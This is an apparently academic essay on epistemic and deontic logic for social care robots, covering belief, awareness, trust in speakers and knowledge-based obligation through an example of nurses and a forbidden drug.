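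Even then, "aware" is an odd word for what is missing. Nurse 2 might be wondering whether Mrs Hall may have the drug. She is then aware of p in any ordinary sense and has information that settles it, but she has not drawn the conclusion. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, rejects the idea that explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness and builds a semantics without it. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, argue that Fagin and Halpern's models are best read from the standpoint of an outside modeller. This is less of a drawback for a robot than for an economist, because the robot is itself modelling the nurse from outside. But the model does not show how things look to her, since it contains sentences she has never considered.

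### Beliefs as stored sentences

Another approach begins with the sentences that an agent holds. In *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984), an agent has an initial set of beliefs in some internal language and a process that derives some of their consequences, though not necessarily all. The robot could model nurse 2 as starting with q and q → p, and as having a process too limited at the end of a shift to combine them. The model explains why she lacks the conclusion p, whereas an awareness set only records that she lacks it.

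To show that a person does *not* believe p, the robot has to assume that it has listed everything she initially believed. If someone told her p without the robot knowing, the list is incomplete. Konolige also develops a theory of inferring ignorance from limits on the information available to the agent.

Lorini and Romero (2019), in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, combine stored sentences with possible worlds. Each agent has a belief base, a set of sentences that need not include everything that follows from them. The agent explicitly believes the sentences in its base. A situation is possible for the agent if every sentence in its base is true there and the situation fits the common ground, the information that all the agents share. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all the situations possible for it. The possible worlds, which Hintikka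 took as given, are therefore computed from the base. Nurse 2's base contains q and q → p but not p. Since p is true in every situation compatible with her base, she believes p implicitly but not explicitly.

Lorini and Romero designed the logic partly for robots. They point out that ordinary epistemic logic can represent only what a robot believes a human *could* believe, given enough time and computing power. With belief bases, the robot can also represent what it believes the human actually believes. In their example, a robot moves a black ball from box 1 to box 2 while a human watches, and each can see that the other is watching. The robot then explicitly believes that she explicitly believes the ball is in box 2. It believes only implicitly that she believes the ball is no longer in box 1, because this takes a further inference. When she moves away and the robot then moves a grey ball,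 her belief base does not change.

Seeing an action adds a sentence to an agent's belief base and never removes one. If a nurse watches the robot put a box in a drawer and take it out again, her base contains both "the box is in the drawer" and its negation. No situation fits both, so she implicitly believes everything. Lorini and Romero leave better ways of updating a base to future work. Lorini and Song (2022) also apply belief bases to the awareness approach. They compute what an agent is aware of from its base, so the designer no longer has to supply a separate set.

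The robot cannot use any of these logics to determine whether nurse 2 has drawn the conclusion. It may have seen her read the chart, but it cannot see her put two facts together. If warning her is little trouble, the robot should presumably do so unless it has evidence that she has already drawn the conclusion.

### Ignorance, unawareness and distraction

A nurse who doesn't know whether Mrs Hall may have the drug can ask, but only if the question has occurred to her. *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott, 2018) describes unawareness as an inability to entertain a proposition, and hence to believe it. This is another reason to doubt axiom 5, under which an agent that does not know something knows that it does not. If nurse 2 has never heard of a new drug interaction, she doesn't think "I don't know about that interaction" either.

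She can still know in general that there are things she has not thought of. Halpern and Rêgo's example is a physician who refers a patient to a cancer specialist, knowing that the specialist is aware of things that could help but not knowing which. With ph for the pharmacist, nurse 2 might be in the same position:

X_n2 ∃x(A_ph x ∧ ¬A_n2 x)

This means that nurse 2 explicitly knows there is something the pharmacist is aware of and she is not. If ∃x came before X_n2, the formula would mean that there is a particular sentence she knows she is unaware of, which is close to absurd. A rule that nurses must consult the pharmacist about unfamiliar combinations relies on the first kind of knowledge. To express it, Halpern and Rêgo let x range over sentences without quantifiers, since including sentences with quantifiers would make the definition of truth circular. They also prove that no program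 can decide for every formula of this logic whether it is valid.

Distraction is also different because it concerns an event. Suppose nurse 2 was in the day room when the doctor gave the instruction but missed it because she was writing up her notes. A robot that assumes she heard it because she was a metre away will wrongly conclude that she knows. In a model published in 2016, each agent was either fully attentive or not attentive at all, and an inattentive agent believed that nothing had happened. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) makes attention selective, so an agent can take in one part of an event and miss another. Nurse 2 might hear that the doctor has moved lunch to one o'clock but miss the part about the drug.

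In an extended version, agents can also assume a default about whatever they missed. If nurse 2's default is that medicines stay as they were, she leaves the room with the false belief B_n2 ¬p. This fits inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice conspicuous things that they do not expect. The models grow exponentially with the number of agents and basic facts, but the paper also gives a language for describing them in which the descriptions grow only linearly.

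Gouidis, Vassiliades and colleagues get a similar effect without possible worlds in *Towards a Formal Framework for Social Robots with Theory of Mind*, which uses the event calculus. An action changes a person's beliefs only if a separate event occurs in which she notices it. If she notices the action and believes that all the conditions for its effect hold, she comes to believe that the effect holds too. The underlying theory also covers partial information. If she sees the doctor sign a form but cannot tell whether it is a stop order, she no longer knows whether the drug is allowed. The theory stores a link between the two questions, so if she later learns that the form was a stop order, she will conclude that the drug is forbidden.

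The robot should respond differently in each case:

| Nurse 2's situation | In symbols | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| She wonders about the drug but has no information | A_n2 p, ¬K_n2 p | An answer to her question |
| The question has never occurred to her | ¬A_n2 p | Somebody to raise the subject |
| She has the premises but not the conclusion | K_n2 p, ¬X_n2 p | A reminder |
| She was in the room but missed the instruction | ¬K_n2 p, perhaps B_n2 ¬p | News that the doctor said something |

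### What a machine knows

DCEC uses the same operators for every agent, and its agents are "human and non-human actors". The robot can therefore write K_c p for an electronic medicine cabinet c, just as it can write K_n2 p for a nurse n2. Computer scientists give such formulas a precise meaning using a model called an interpreted system.

Each agent in an interpreted system has a local state, which is all the information it holds at a given moment. The local states of all the agents and the state of their environment make up the global state. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* treats two global states as indistinguishable for an agent if its local state is the same in both. The agent then knows φ if φ is true in every possible situation of the system where the agent has its current local state.

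Suppose the cabinet's local state is a single bit, which changes from 0 to 1 when a stop order for Mrs Hall's drug arrives. If nothing else can set the bit to 1, a cabinet whose bit is 1 knows p. If a power cut can also set it to 1, a cabinet with the same local state does not know p, even if the doctor has stopped the drug. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* makes the general point that one usually cannot tell whether a machine knows something from its local state alone, without also knowing what else could have produced that state.

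Logical omniscience does no harm here. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* says that a processor knows φ, in this sense, if it could deduce φ from the information available to it, whether or not it does so. The definition also yields all the axioms of S5. If stop orders sometimes arrive late, a cabinet whose bit is 0 does not know whether the drug is forbidden, and by axiom 5 it knows that it does not know, even though one bit is too little to store a separate belief about its own ignorance. K_c p describes what the cabinet's state is evidence for, and an engineer can use it without supposing that the cabinet reasons.

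It is harder to say what a robot knows when its program contains a test for knowledge, such as "if you know that nurse 2 does not know, tell her". What the robot knows depends on which situations can arise, which in turn depends on what the instruction makes it do. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* reports that such a program may have no consistent interpretation, exactly one, or several, and that finding its interpretations can be difficult even when there are finitely many states.

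### Why anyone would ascribe beliefs to a machine

An engineer could describe the cabinet in terms of bits instead of using the word "knows". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, explains why this is often impractical. Even with a complete listing of a program, we usually cannot observe its current state, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. We may still be able to work out that it has mistaken one customer for another, predict what it will do next, and look at the code only to find the source of the false belief. McCarthy calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine.

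McCarthy also gives criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The set should contain the "obvious" consequences of its members, which is a much weaker requirement than logical omniscience. It should change in reasonable ways as information comes in, be as consistent as possible, and make the machine's behaviour look like an attempt to reach its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, we should prefer the smaller, so we ascribe no beliefs to a stone because the empty set explains its behaviour just as well as any other.

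McCarthy's notorious example is a thermostat, which on his account can believe that the room is too hot, too cold or all right, but has no beliefs about whether the heating is on or about its own beliefs. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers. But McCarthy had already granted that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, that he chose the example partly as a provocation, and that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold". The case for ascribing beliefs is stronger for systems that people cannot understand at a glance. When McCarthy's own house overheated, the question was whether one thermostat wrongly "believed" that it was too cold upstairs or another wrongly "believed" that the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck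 valve, which had kept a controller from shutting off the water when it "tried" to. The controller did not know that it had failed, so it could not report the failure.

Daniel Dennett, whose views McCarthy regarded as similar, gave the strategy its usual name, the intentional stance. To predict a chess program's move, we assume that it wants to win and has the information on the board, and ask what move would then be rational. Dennett went further than McCarthy's practical case and held that to have beliefs is to be reliably predictable in this way. David Chalmers avoids that commitment in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that we can understand language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that Chalmers's definition of a quasi-belief matches the interpretive definition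 of belief exactly, except that Chalmers only stipulates it as the meaning of a new word. A robot that writes B_m φ about a language model m needs to attribute only a quasi-belief to the model to predict what it will do.

Saying that a machine knows something does not imply that it is conscious. The definition of knowledge in an interpreted system does not mention experience, and a one-bit cabinet satisfies it. McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time because a machine may have some beliefs and no feelings. These definitions also give no ground for denying that some machine is conscious. A norm that protects beings because they can suffer needs a separate premise about who can suffer, which no formula of the form K_a φ supplies.

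### What an organisation knows

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* assumes that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. It concedes that this is not true of normal humans, but argues that the assumption fits organisations and other strategic actors better because they deliberate more. An organisation has files, meetings and time, but its information is scattered. Suppose the pharmacist knows that Mrs Hall takes a blood thinner, the ward manager knows the rule about blood thinners, and they never discuss her. Does the care home know that she must not have the drug?

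*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* defines three operators for a group G. E_G p means that everyone in the group knows p, and C_G p means that p is common knowledge. Both are false here. D_G p means that the group has *distributed* knowledge of p, which means that p is true in every world that no member can rule out. The pharmacist rules out the worlds where q is false and the manager rules out those where q → p is false, so D_G p is true. The defence of DCEC seems to describe an organisation that knows things in this third sense, having pooled every file and drawn every conclusion. That may be a fair standard for what a care home should have worked out, but it poorly predicts what the staff will do.

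Pooling works even less well for beliefs, because beliefs can conflict. If the drug is forbidden according to the pharmacy's records and allowed according to the ward's, no possible world fits both, and a care home that believed every consequence of its records would believe everything. Another logic in Fagin and Halpern's 1985 paper avoids this by modelling one agent as if several minds shared its head. What one of these minds believes can conflict with what another believes. Although this is a model of a single reasoner, it suits an organisation well. The home can believe p in one department and ¬p in another without believing both together anywhere.

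McCarthy is also willing to attribute beliefs to corporations without assuming that they store sentences. If the care home keeps ordering the drug for Mrs Hall, the easiest way to explain its behaviour may be to say it believes she is allowed to have it, even if every nurse privately believes otherwise. A robot that stores a belief of "the care home" should record which sense of belief it means. To work out whom to warn, it needs information about what particular people believe.

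### The objection to hidden mental states

Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that robotics relies too heavily on inferring what is in people's heads. Theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states, has become the field's main model of social interaction. Jung traces this model to three assumptions. The first is that meaning starts as a hidden state, which causes behaviour that an observer decodes to recover the state. The second is that understanding people requires inference rather than taking part in an interaction with them. The third is that behaviour and its context contain everything a passive observer needs.

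Jung finds all three unrealistic. A hand raised in a corridor has only a potential meaning, and it becomes a greeting if the other person treats it as one. Saying "thank you" may be just what the situation calls for, whatever the speaker feels. This view draws on conversation analysis, the detailed study of how people take turns and repair misunderstandings. Jung therefore wants robots to learn how to enter an interaction, keep it going and repair it when it goes wrong. As evidence that this can work without mental states, Jung cites language models, which produce sensible replies by predicting what comes next. Jung also cites a 2016 study by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues of autonomous cars that interact with human drivers.

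The evidence that machines represent what others believe is weaker than it looks. Sadigh and colleagues predicted each driver's behaviour by assuming that the driver maximises a reward function learned from data, which is close to ascribing a goal. A sensible reply from a language model does not show whether the model represented the speaker's beliefs.

A better reply starts from Jung's concession that theory of mind is valuable and covers some of the situations people find themselves in. Those include situations governed by norms about information. Nurse 2 asks for the box, the robot fetches it, and she thanks it and leaves. The interaction succeeds completely, but Mrs Hall still gets a drug that she must not have. What went wrong depends on whether the doctor's instruction reached nurse 2 ten minutes earlier, and smooth coordination in the present does not show whether it did. Some norms,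 such as the resident's right that visitors not learn of her treatment, cannot be stated without mentioning knowledge.

The logic also assumes less than the view Jung criticises. On the interpreted-systems account, K_n2 p summarises what the nurse has seen and heard, much of which happened in plain view. It doesn't require a hidden state that causes her behaviour. Sometimes the robot does have to guess at something unobserved, such as whether she drew a conclusion. An argument McCarthy made in 1979 can be used to defend such guesses. He held that science has gained more from boldly postulating hidden structures, and retracting the mistakes, than from refusing to postulate any. He asks us to imagine a strict behaviourist trying to understand a computer without supposing that it has a memory.

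Jung's criticism of the passive observer still holds despite this reply. From across the day room, the robot often cannot tell whether nurse 2 is ignorant, distracted or about to send the box back to the pharmacy, and more cameras would not settle it. Jung recommends treating a robot's action partly as a probe, a hypothesis about the situation that the other person's response can correct. Here the obvious probe is to ask, "Did you hear what the doctor said about Mrs Hall's medicine?" If nurse 2 looks puzzled, the robot has learned something it could not have learned by watching, and it can store the result as ¬K_n2 p.

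## Knowing that someone has said something

From nurse 2's answer, the robot can tell whether she heard the doctor. But people do not believe everything they hear, and a robot that treats hearing as believing will misjudge whom it has to warn. Even for the doctor and nurse 1, there are four claims to keep apart:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| S_dn1 p | The doctor said to nurse 1 that Mrs Hall must not have the drug |
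| K_r S_dn1 p | The robot knows that the doctor said this |
| B_n1 B_d p | Nurse 1 believes that the doctor believes it |
| B_n1 p | Nurse 1 believes it herself |

Suppose the doctor is passing on a consultant's decision and has mixed up two residents. Nurse 1 has read the consultant's letter and notices the mistake. The robot knows that the doctor said p, and nurse 1 believes that the doctor believes p. But p is false, and nurse 1 does not believe it.

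### What follows from overhearing the doctor

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* lists a DCEC rule for speech in its appendix. If a speaker s says φ to a hearer h (S_sh φ), then h believes that s believes φ (B_h B_s φ). In the full notation, every operator also includes a time, and the rule uses the same time for the utterance and both beliefs. The rule does not require the speaker to be sincere.

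Together with three other rules, this lets the robot work out something about nurse 1 from what it overheard. Perc_r φ means "the robot perceives that φ".

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perc_r S_dn1 p | Given |
| 2 | K_r S_dn1 p | From 1, because whoever perceives something knows it |
| 3 | K_r B_n1 B_d p | From 2 and the rule for speech, because the robot knows whatever it could prove from what it knows |
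| 4 | B_n1 B_d p | From 3, because whatever the robot knows is true |

The derivation cannot go on to B_n1 p, because DCEC has no rule that removes the inner B_d from line 4. It cannot reach p either, since all four lines hold in the case of the mixed-up residents, where p is false. Even B_d p does not follow, because nurse 1 may be wrong about what the doctor believes. In the two-box drawing, the robot had K_r p just because it had heard the doctor, but under these rules it has only K_r S_dn1 p.

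### Sincerity, competence and trust

Two premises close the gap between the doctor's words and the facts. She is sincere about p if she says it only when she believes it, S_dn1 p → B_d p. She is competent about p if she believes it only when it is true, B_d p → p. What the robot can conclude depends on which premises hold and on who accepts them:

| To conclude | Add |
|---|---|
| B_d p | S_dn1 p → B_d p |
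| p | S_dn1 p → B_d p, and B_d p → p |
| K_r p | The robot knows both of those implications |
| B_n1 p | B_n1(B_d p → p) |
| K_r B_n1 p | K_r B_n1(B_d p → p) |

Nurse 1 will believe p if she trusts the doctor's competence, even if the doctor is not competent. The table doesn't include trust in the doctor's sincerity as a condition because the rule for speech already provides it. In effect, every hearer in DCEC trusts every speaker to mean what they say. Leturc and Bonnet, in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, treat this kind of trust separately from trust in a speaker's reliability, the focus of much earlier work on trust.

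Competence also varies with the subject. *A Logic of Expertise* (2021) starts from the fact that sincere people say false things about subjects outside their expertise. It calls a statement sound if it becomes true once we ignore whatever is outside the speaker's expertise. Suppose a receptionist says that the doctor has stopped Mrs Hall's drug because of her kidneys, when the reason is her blood thinner. The receptionist knows about stop orders but not about kidneys, so the statement is false but sound, and the robot can still learn that the drug has been stopped.

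Sometimes the doctor makes p true by saying it. If she is entitled to forbid drugs and is giving an order, the home's rules include S_dn1 p → p, and the robot can infer p without knowing what she believes. An order based on a wrong diagnosis is still in force until she withdraws it. A robot that infers norms from what its users say needs such a premise about authority for each speaker and subject.

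### Five hard cases for the rule

The rule for speech works well when a doctor talks to a nurse about medicines, but less well when the speaker is a liar. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) defines a speaker who says φ as truthful if she believes φ, lying if she believes ¬φ, and bluffing if she believes neither. A truthful statement can therefore be false. Suppose Mrs Hall's nephew, v, often lies about her medicines. He tells nurse 1 that p, and she believes that he does not believe it, B_n1 ¬B_v p. The rule still adds that she believes he does, B_n1 B_v p. Her beliefs now contradict each other, and because agents in DCEC believe everything that can be proved from their beliefs, she believes every statement, including that every resident may have every drug.

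How the robot should handle a joke depends on what S means. Suppose the doctor tells nurse 1, with a wink, that Mrs Hall must not win at cards again. If S covers every sentence that anyone utters, nurse 1 comes to believe that the doctor means it. If S covers only serious assertions, the robot should not write an S formula, and the rule causes no error, but the program that turns speech into formulas then has to recognise the joke.

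A hearer can also mishear. The doctor says "Mrs Hall" and nurse 1 hears "Mrs Hull". The rule starts from what the doctor said, so it gives nurse 1 a belief about Mrs Hall that she does not have. It would be better to start from what the hearer thinks the speaker said, as in B_h S_sh φ → B_h B_s φ. The robot can mishear too. Line 1 of the derivation is then false, but the later lines are derived as if the robot knew what was said. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) describes a smart meeting room that uses DCEC and picks up speech through microphones and a transcription program. A separate program suggests likely matches for names that the transcription has misspelt. Such a guess justifies a belief about what somebody said, but not the knowledge that K_r represents.

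The rule does not cover eavesdroppers. It applies only to the hearer named in S_dn1 p, so the robot cannot use it to derive any belief for a cleaner who was listening at the door. The robot is also an eavesdropper, so it can prove that nurse 1 believes that the doctor believes p, but not that the robot itself believes that the doctor believes p.

Finally, suppose the doctor records a message at eight in the morning and a loudspeaker plays it at eight in the evening. The appendix gives no rule about what people believe after a public announcement, but the designer could treat the playback as the doctor speaking to each person in the room. Everyone would then believe that she believes the message when it plays, though she may have changed her mind at noon. Dating her belief to the morning does not help, because DCEC carries beliefs forward in time. People who believe that she believed the message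 in the morning must also believe that she still does.

### Exceptions and trust

The simplest repair is to add an exception:

S_sh φ ∧ ¬B_h ¬B_s φ → B_h B_s φ

The hearer now believes that the speaker believes φ unless she already thinks the speaker doesn't, which handles the nephew's case. The exception has to depend on the hearer's opinion rather than the speaker's honesty, because people believe liars they don't suspect. But the robot can seldom prove that nurse 1 has no suspicions. It has to assume so until it has evidence to the contrary, and then withdraw any conclusions it based on that assumption.

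A similar choice arises over whether the hearer believes φ. Van Ditmarsch models three kinds of hearer, who differ in how they respond when someone tells them something they already believe is false. One accepts it anyway and ends up with inconsistent beliefs, another ignores it, and a third accepts it and gives up enough old beliefs to stay consistent. To predict how nurse 1 will respond, a robot needs to know which kind of hearer she resembles with each speaker.

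Logics of trust make this dependence on the speaker explicit. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) uses the example of a tweet that hackers posted from the Associated Press account in April 2013, reporting two explosions in the White House. The S&P 500 share index fell 0.95 percent within two minutes, and one former trader blamed trading programs that monitor the news.

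Their model has three worlds. In w1, the White House is safe and the tweet is about a wedding. In w2, the actual world, the White House is safe but the tweet reports explosions. In w3, the tweet correctly reports explosions. Anyone who has read the tweet can rule out w1. The tweet is *trustworthy* in w3, where it matches the facts, but not in w2. Whether it is *trusted* depends on the reader's attitude. Readers who trust the agency consider only w3, so they believe that the economy is about to decline.

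The hackers knew what the tweet would say before it appeared, so they knew that people who trusted the agency would believe there had been explosions, although the hackers themselves did not. The robot needs the same ability. If it knows that the doctor said p and that nurse 1 trusts her, it can predict that nurse 1 believes p, even if the robot doesn't trust the doctor. If public information rules out every world in which a source the reader trusts is trustworthy, the reader believes everything under this logic. Jiang and colleagues do not explain how she should then revise her trust.

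*Who's the Expert?* (2022) gives a way to resolve conflicting reports. In its example, a perfectly reliable source says that patient 1 has a certain condition. Dr A says that patient 2 has it too, and Dr B says that patient 2 does not, so they cannot both be experts on the condition. Dr A then says that patient 1 does not have it, which is false, so Dr A is not an expert on it. A robot that presumes expertise until it learns otherwise will now believe Dr B about patient 2. To reason this way, the robot must remember who said what. *From Signed Information to Belief* has the same aim, and keeps each piece of information attached to its source so that an agent can check everyone who passed it on.

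The robot can warn nurse 2 by saying "The doctor told nurse 1 that Mrs Hall must not have the drug" (S_rn2 S_dn1 p). The robot knows this report is true. If it says only "Mrs Hall must not have the drug" (S_rn2 p), it also vouches for the truth of what the doctor said. Whether it has permission to announce either statement is a separate question.

### "Says" in access control

In computer security, access-control logics help a system decide who may open a file or use a printer. Most of them contain formulas of the form "k says φ", where k is a person or a program. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic*, read this as a public commitment, meaning that k has issued statements which, together with other information in the system, imply φ. The formula doesn't depend on what k believes, so authorised users are bound by their statements even when they lie.

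In their example, professor A wants student B to have access to a resource unless C, who supervises B, objects. A therefore issues this statement:

¬(C says ¬access(B)) → access(B)

To grant access, the system must establish that C has not objected. Many access-control logics cannot do this, because no collection of signed certificates can show that C said nothing beyond what they record. Cramer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the statements each party has issued as a complete account of what that party supports. In practice, the system then needs either a central store of all statements or C to answer honestly when asked.

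The robot has the same difficulty with nurse 2. It can hear the doctor tell nurse 1, but it cannot confirm by listening that nobody has told nurse 2. If the care home logged every instruction and its recipients in one place, the robot could look up who had not received an instruction; otherwise it has to ask.

In this logic, each agent can see everything the others say and also what they do not say. Cramer and colleagues point out that this is reasonable for public statements but would be unreasonable if "says" described an inner state such as knowledge. Hirsch and Clarkson (2013), however, do include belief in their access-control logic. *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* gives each agent a set of beliefs, called its worldview, and counts "k says φ" as true exactly when φ is in k's worldview.

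The two readings give different results when one agent speaks for another. Hirsch and Clarkson describe a guard that allows printing if the print server says so. The server can delegate this power to a user by stating that the user speaks for it, and from then on the server says whatever the user says. On their reading, the server also *believes* whatever the user says. This is harmless for a print server, because the guard uses no other information about it. But when a nurse is authorised to speak for a doctor, what the nurse says does not change what the doctor believes. The robot can use "says" as a record of commitments when it decides whether a medicine cabinet may open, but it needs S and B as separate operators to predict what nurse 2 will do.

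### Announcements as changes to the possible worlds

Dynamic epistemic logic computes how each agent's knowledge and beliefs change after an event that some people see or hear and others do not. Take the two boxes as they were before the doctor spoke, when neither nurse could tell the actual world w1, where p is true, from w2, where p is false. If the doctor announces p to the whole day room, the logic deletes w2, leaving only w1, so p becomes common knowledge.

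Now suppose that the doctor tells nurse 1 alone, while nurse 2 is down the corridor and suspects nothing. Deleting w2 would be a mistake, because nurse 2 still considers it possible. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Slawomir Solecki published a general method for such cases, now called product update. It describes the event by a drawing of its own:

- In event e, the doctor tells nurse 1 that p. This can happen only in a world where p is true.
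- In event f, nothing happens. This is possible in any world.

Event e takes place. Nurse 1 knows this, but nurse 2 thinks the event is f. If f had taken place, both would have thought so. The update pairs each old world with each event that can happen in it. Someone considers a pair possible if she considered its world possible before and considers its event possible now.

| New world | Is p true? | Nurse 1 considers possible | Nurse 2 considers possible |
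|---|---|---|---|
| (w1, e), the actual one | Yes | (w1, e) | (w1, f), (w2, f) |
| (w1, f) | Yes | (w1, f), (w2, f) | (w1, f), (w2, f) |
| (w2, f) | No | (w1, f), (w2, f) | (w1, f), (w2, f) |

In the actual world, nurse 1 now believes p. Nurse 2 is still uncertain about p and wrongly believes that nurse 1 is too. She does not consider the actual world possible, so her state is one of belief rather than knowledge. The model now has three worlds instead of two, because the private conversation made the actual situation differ from what nurse 2 thinks it is.

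If the robot overhears without anyone noticing, the drawing needs another event, in which the doctor tells nurse 1 and the robot listens. Nurse 1 mistakes this event for e, and nurse 2 mistakes it for f. The update then gives four worlds. But if nurse 2 watches the conversation through a window and knows that the doctor is telling nurse 1 whether the drug is forbidden, two worlds are enough. She cannot tell whether the doctor said p or ¬p, but she knows that nurse 1 now knows which.

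All these updates assume that the doctor says only what is true and that nurse 1 believes her at once. Jiang and colleagues observe that the Associated Press tweet would not count as an announcement in the standard logic. *True Lies* (2016) describes an alternative in which hearers accept an announcement whether or not it is true. This logic keeps the worlds where p is false and deletes only the arrows that lead to them. If w2 is the actual world and someone falsely announces p, w2 remains, but the nurses now consider only w1 possible.

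The alternative models only the effect on the audience and does not represent the speaker. Van Ditmarsch shows that "the doctor lies that p" can't be treated as a false announcement by an outsider that the doctor believes p, because that update also removes the doctor's own arrows to the worlds where she doesn't believe p. She is then deceived by her own lie, and her beliefs become inconsistent. A better update changes only the hearer's arrows. A trusting hearer then believes p and also believes that the speaker believes p, whereas DCEC's rule yields only the belief about the speaker.

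Even a trusting hearer cannot believe everything she is told. If the robot says to nurse 2, "You don't know this, but Mrs Hall must not have the drug", the sentence may be true when the robot starts speaking and false by the time it finishes. Once nurse 2 believes the part about the drug, she can no longer accept that she doesn't know it.

### Belief updates in robot dialogue

Briggs and Scheutz (2012), in *Multi-modal Belief Updates in Multi-Robot Human-Robot Dialogue Interactions*, built an early system that updates beliefs from speech. A human operator gives spoken commands to a small drone and a wheeled transport robot. Their main rule is that an agent believes every proposition it can infer from an utterance it hears. They limit how far this inference goes, to a single step in their case study. When a new belief conflicts with old ones, the robot drops the old ones.

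This rule goes further than DCEC's because the hearer comes to believe φ, not just that the speaker believes it. Briggs and Scheutz justify this by assuming that nobody lies, which they expect to hold when people and robots work together. They make no separate assumption about the speaker's competence, though their rule needs one. The rule applies to whoever hears the utterance, so it handles eavesdroppers better than DCEC does.

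Other rules cover particular kinds of utterance. When the operator said "Transport, go to alpha", both robots inferred that the transport had the goal of reaching alpha, that the operator wanted to be told when it arrived, and that the operator wanted to know whether it had heard. The transport replied "Okay", so the operator knew it had heard. The operator then told the drone to follow the transport and later asked where it was going. Nobody had told the drone its destination, but it inferred the answer from its own order and the transport's, which it had overheard. It replied, "Commander, I am going to alpha with transport."

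The acknowledgements also give some protection against mishearing, since an order that gets no "okay" may not have been heard correctly. The system does not handle lies or jokes. The case study shows that the rules can run on real robots in a short conversation, but it included no measurements. Briggs and Scheutz planned an experiment to compare teams with and without belief modelling.

Peveler and colleagues' smart room uses DCEC to reason about people who have missed something. If the room believes φ, and believes that someone in it either believes ¬φ or doesn't believe φ, it tells that person φ. In a test, one of two people left the room, and the other then moved a block and changed the goal of their task. When the first person returned and acted on the old goal, the room took about three quarters of a second on average to show both goals side by side. The last formal requirement is that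 the room tell the person φ. Under DCEC's rule for speech, the returning person would then believe only that the room believes the goal has changed. They would believe that it has changed only if they also trusted the room.

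## Does a duty depend on what the agent knows?

Suppose nurse 2 gives Mrs Hall the drug without having heard that Mrs Hall must not have it. Either the nurse failed in a duty without knowing it, or she had no such duty until somebody told her. A robot that records breaches, or plans around what the staff ought to do, has to decide which is true. Logicians have defined "ought" in both ways.

### The doctor next door

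Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan begin *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* with Uma, a physician whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma does not know this, so on their view she has no obligation to treat him. Once Sam's daughter Ann tells her, Uma has an obligation to treat him or to send for help.

Their model consists of histories, which are sequences of everything that happens. Uma sees only some of the events in a history, and otherwise notices only that time has passed. She knows whatever is true in every history that fits what she has seen. Each history also has a value, on a scale that everybody shares:

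| | Uma treats Sam | Uma does not treat Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is well | 1 | 2 |

Treating Sam when he is well scores lower than leaving him alone, because offering treatment to a healthy man embarrasses a doctor. An action is *good* at a given point if all the best ways of continuing from there include it, so treating Sam is good if he is ill and not if he is well. An agent has a knowledge-based obligation to perform an action if the action is hers to perform and she knows that it is good.

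Before Ann's visit, treating Sam is good, but Uma does not know this because she cannot rule out the histories in which he is well. Ann never lies in this model, so her message occurs only in histories where Sam is ill. When Uma hears it, she can rule out the second row of the table, and treating him is better in every history that remains. She becomes obliged to treat him at that moment, although his condition has not changed.

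New information can create an obligation of this kind but can never remove one. If an action is good in every history that Uma considers possible, it is still good in every history that remains after she rules some out. In medicine, though, new information should sometimes remove a duty. If a nurse tells Uma that her patient is allergic to the usual drug, Uma should no longer have a duty to give it. Pacuit and colleagues therefore add a weaker *default* obligation, which requires only that the action be good in the most plausible histories. Uma starts with a default obligation to give the usual drug because allergies are unusual. The nurse's news rules out the usual histories, and among the rest a different drug is best. A care robot can seldom rule out every surprise, so nearly all its duties would have to be default ones.

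Grossi, Kooi and colleagues (2021), in *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation*, model Uma's case with conditional obligations. In their logic, an agent ought to see to it that φ given ψ if φ holds in the best of the ψ-worlds that the agent cannot rule out. Uma already has a conditional duty to treat Sam given that he is ill, and it becomes a plain duty when she learns that he is. They call this step epistemic detachment. It requires the agent to know that the condition is true, whereas factual detachment requires only that it be true. Plain duties can also lapse in this logic without a separate default version. For example, Driss ought to arrive at a party on time because he promised to, but when he sees a car accident on the way, he ought to help instead.

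Under Pacuit and colleagues' definition, oddly, there may be no individual obligation to act when several people could. Suppose that the robot and nurse 1 both know that nurse 2 needs a warning, and that one warning is enough. The robot gives it in some of the best histories and nurse 1 gives it in others. Neither gives it in all of them, so neither has an obligation. Pacuit and colleagues accept this result for the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. In the version they retell, which later research found exaggerated, 38 neighbours saw or heard the murder without helping. They hold that the neighbours had an obligation as a group but not individually. In the robot's case, both parties know all the relevant facts, so ignorance plays no part and the definition seems wrong to exclude a duty.

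### Objective and subjective oughts

A good action, in Pacuit and colleagues' sense, is what an agent *objectively* ought to do, meaning what is best given the facts. An agent *subjectively* ought to do what is best given what it knows or believes. Ann, who knows that her father is ill, can truly say that Uma ought to be at his bedside, but Uma has no reason to go because she does not know he is ill.

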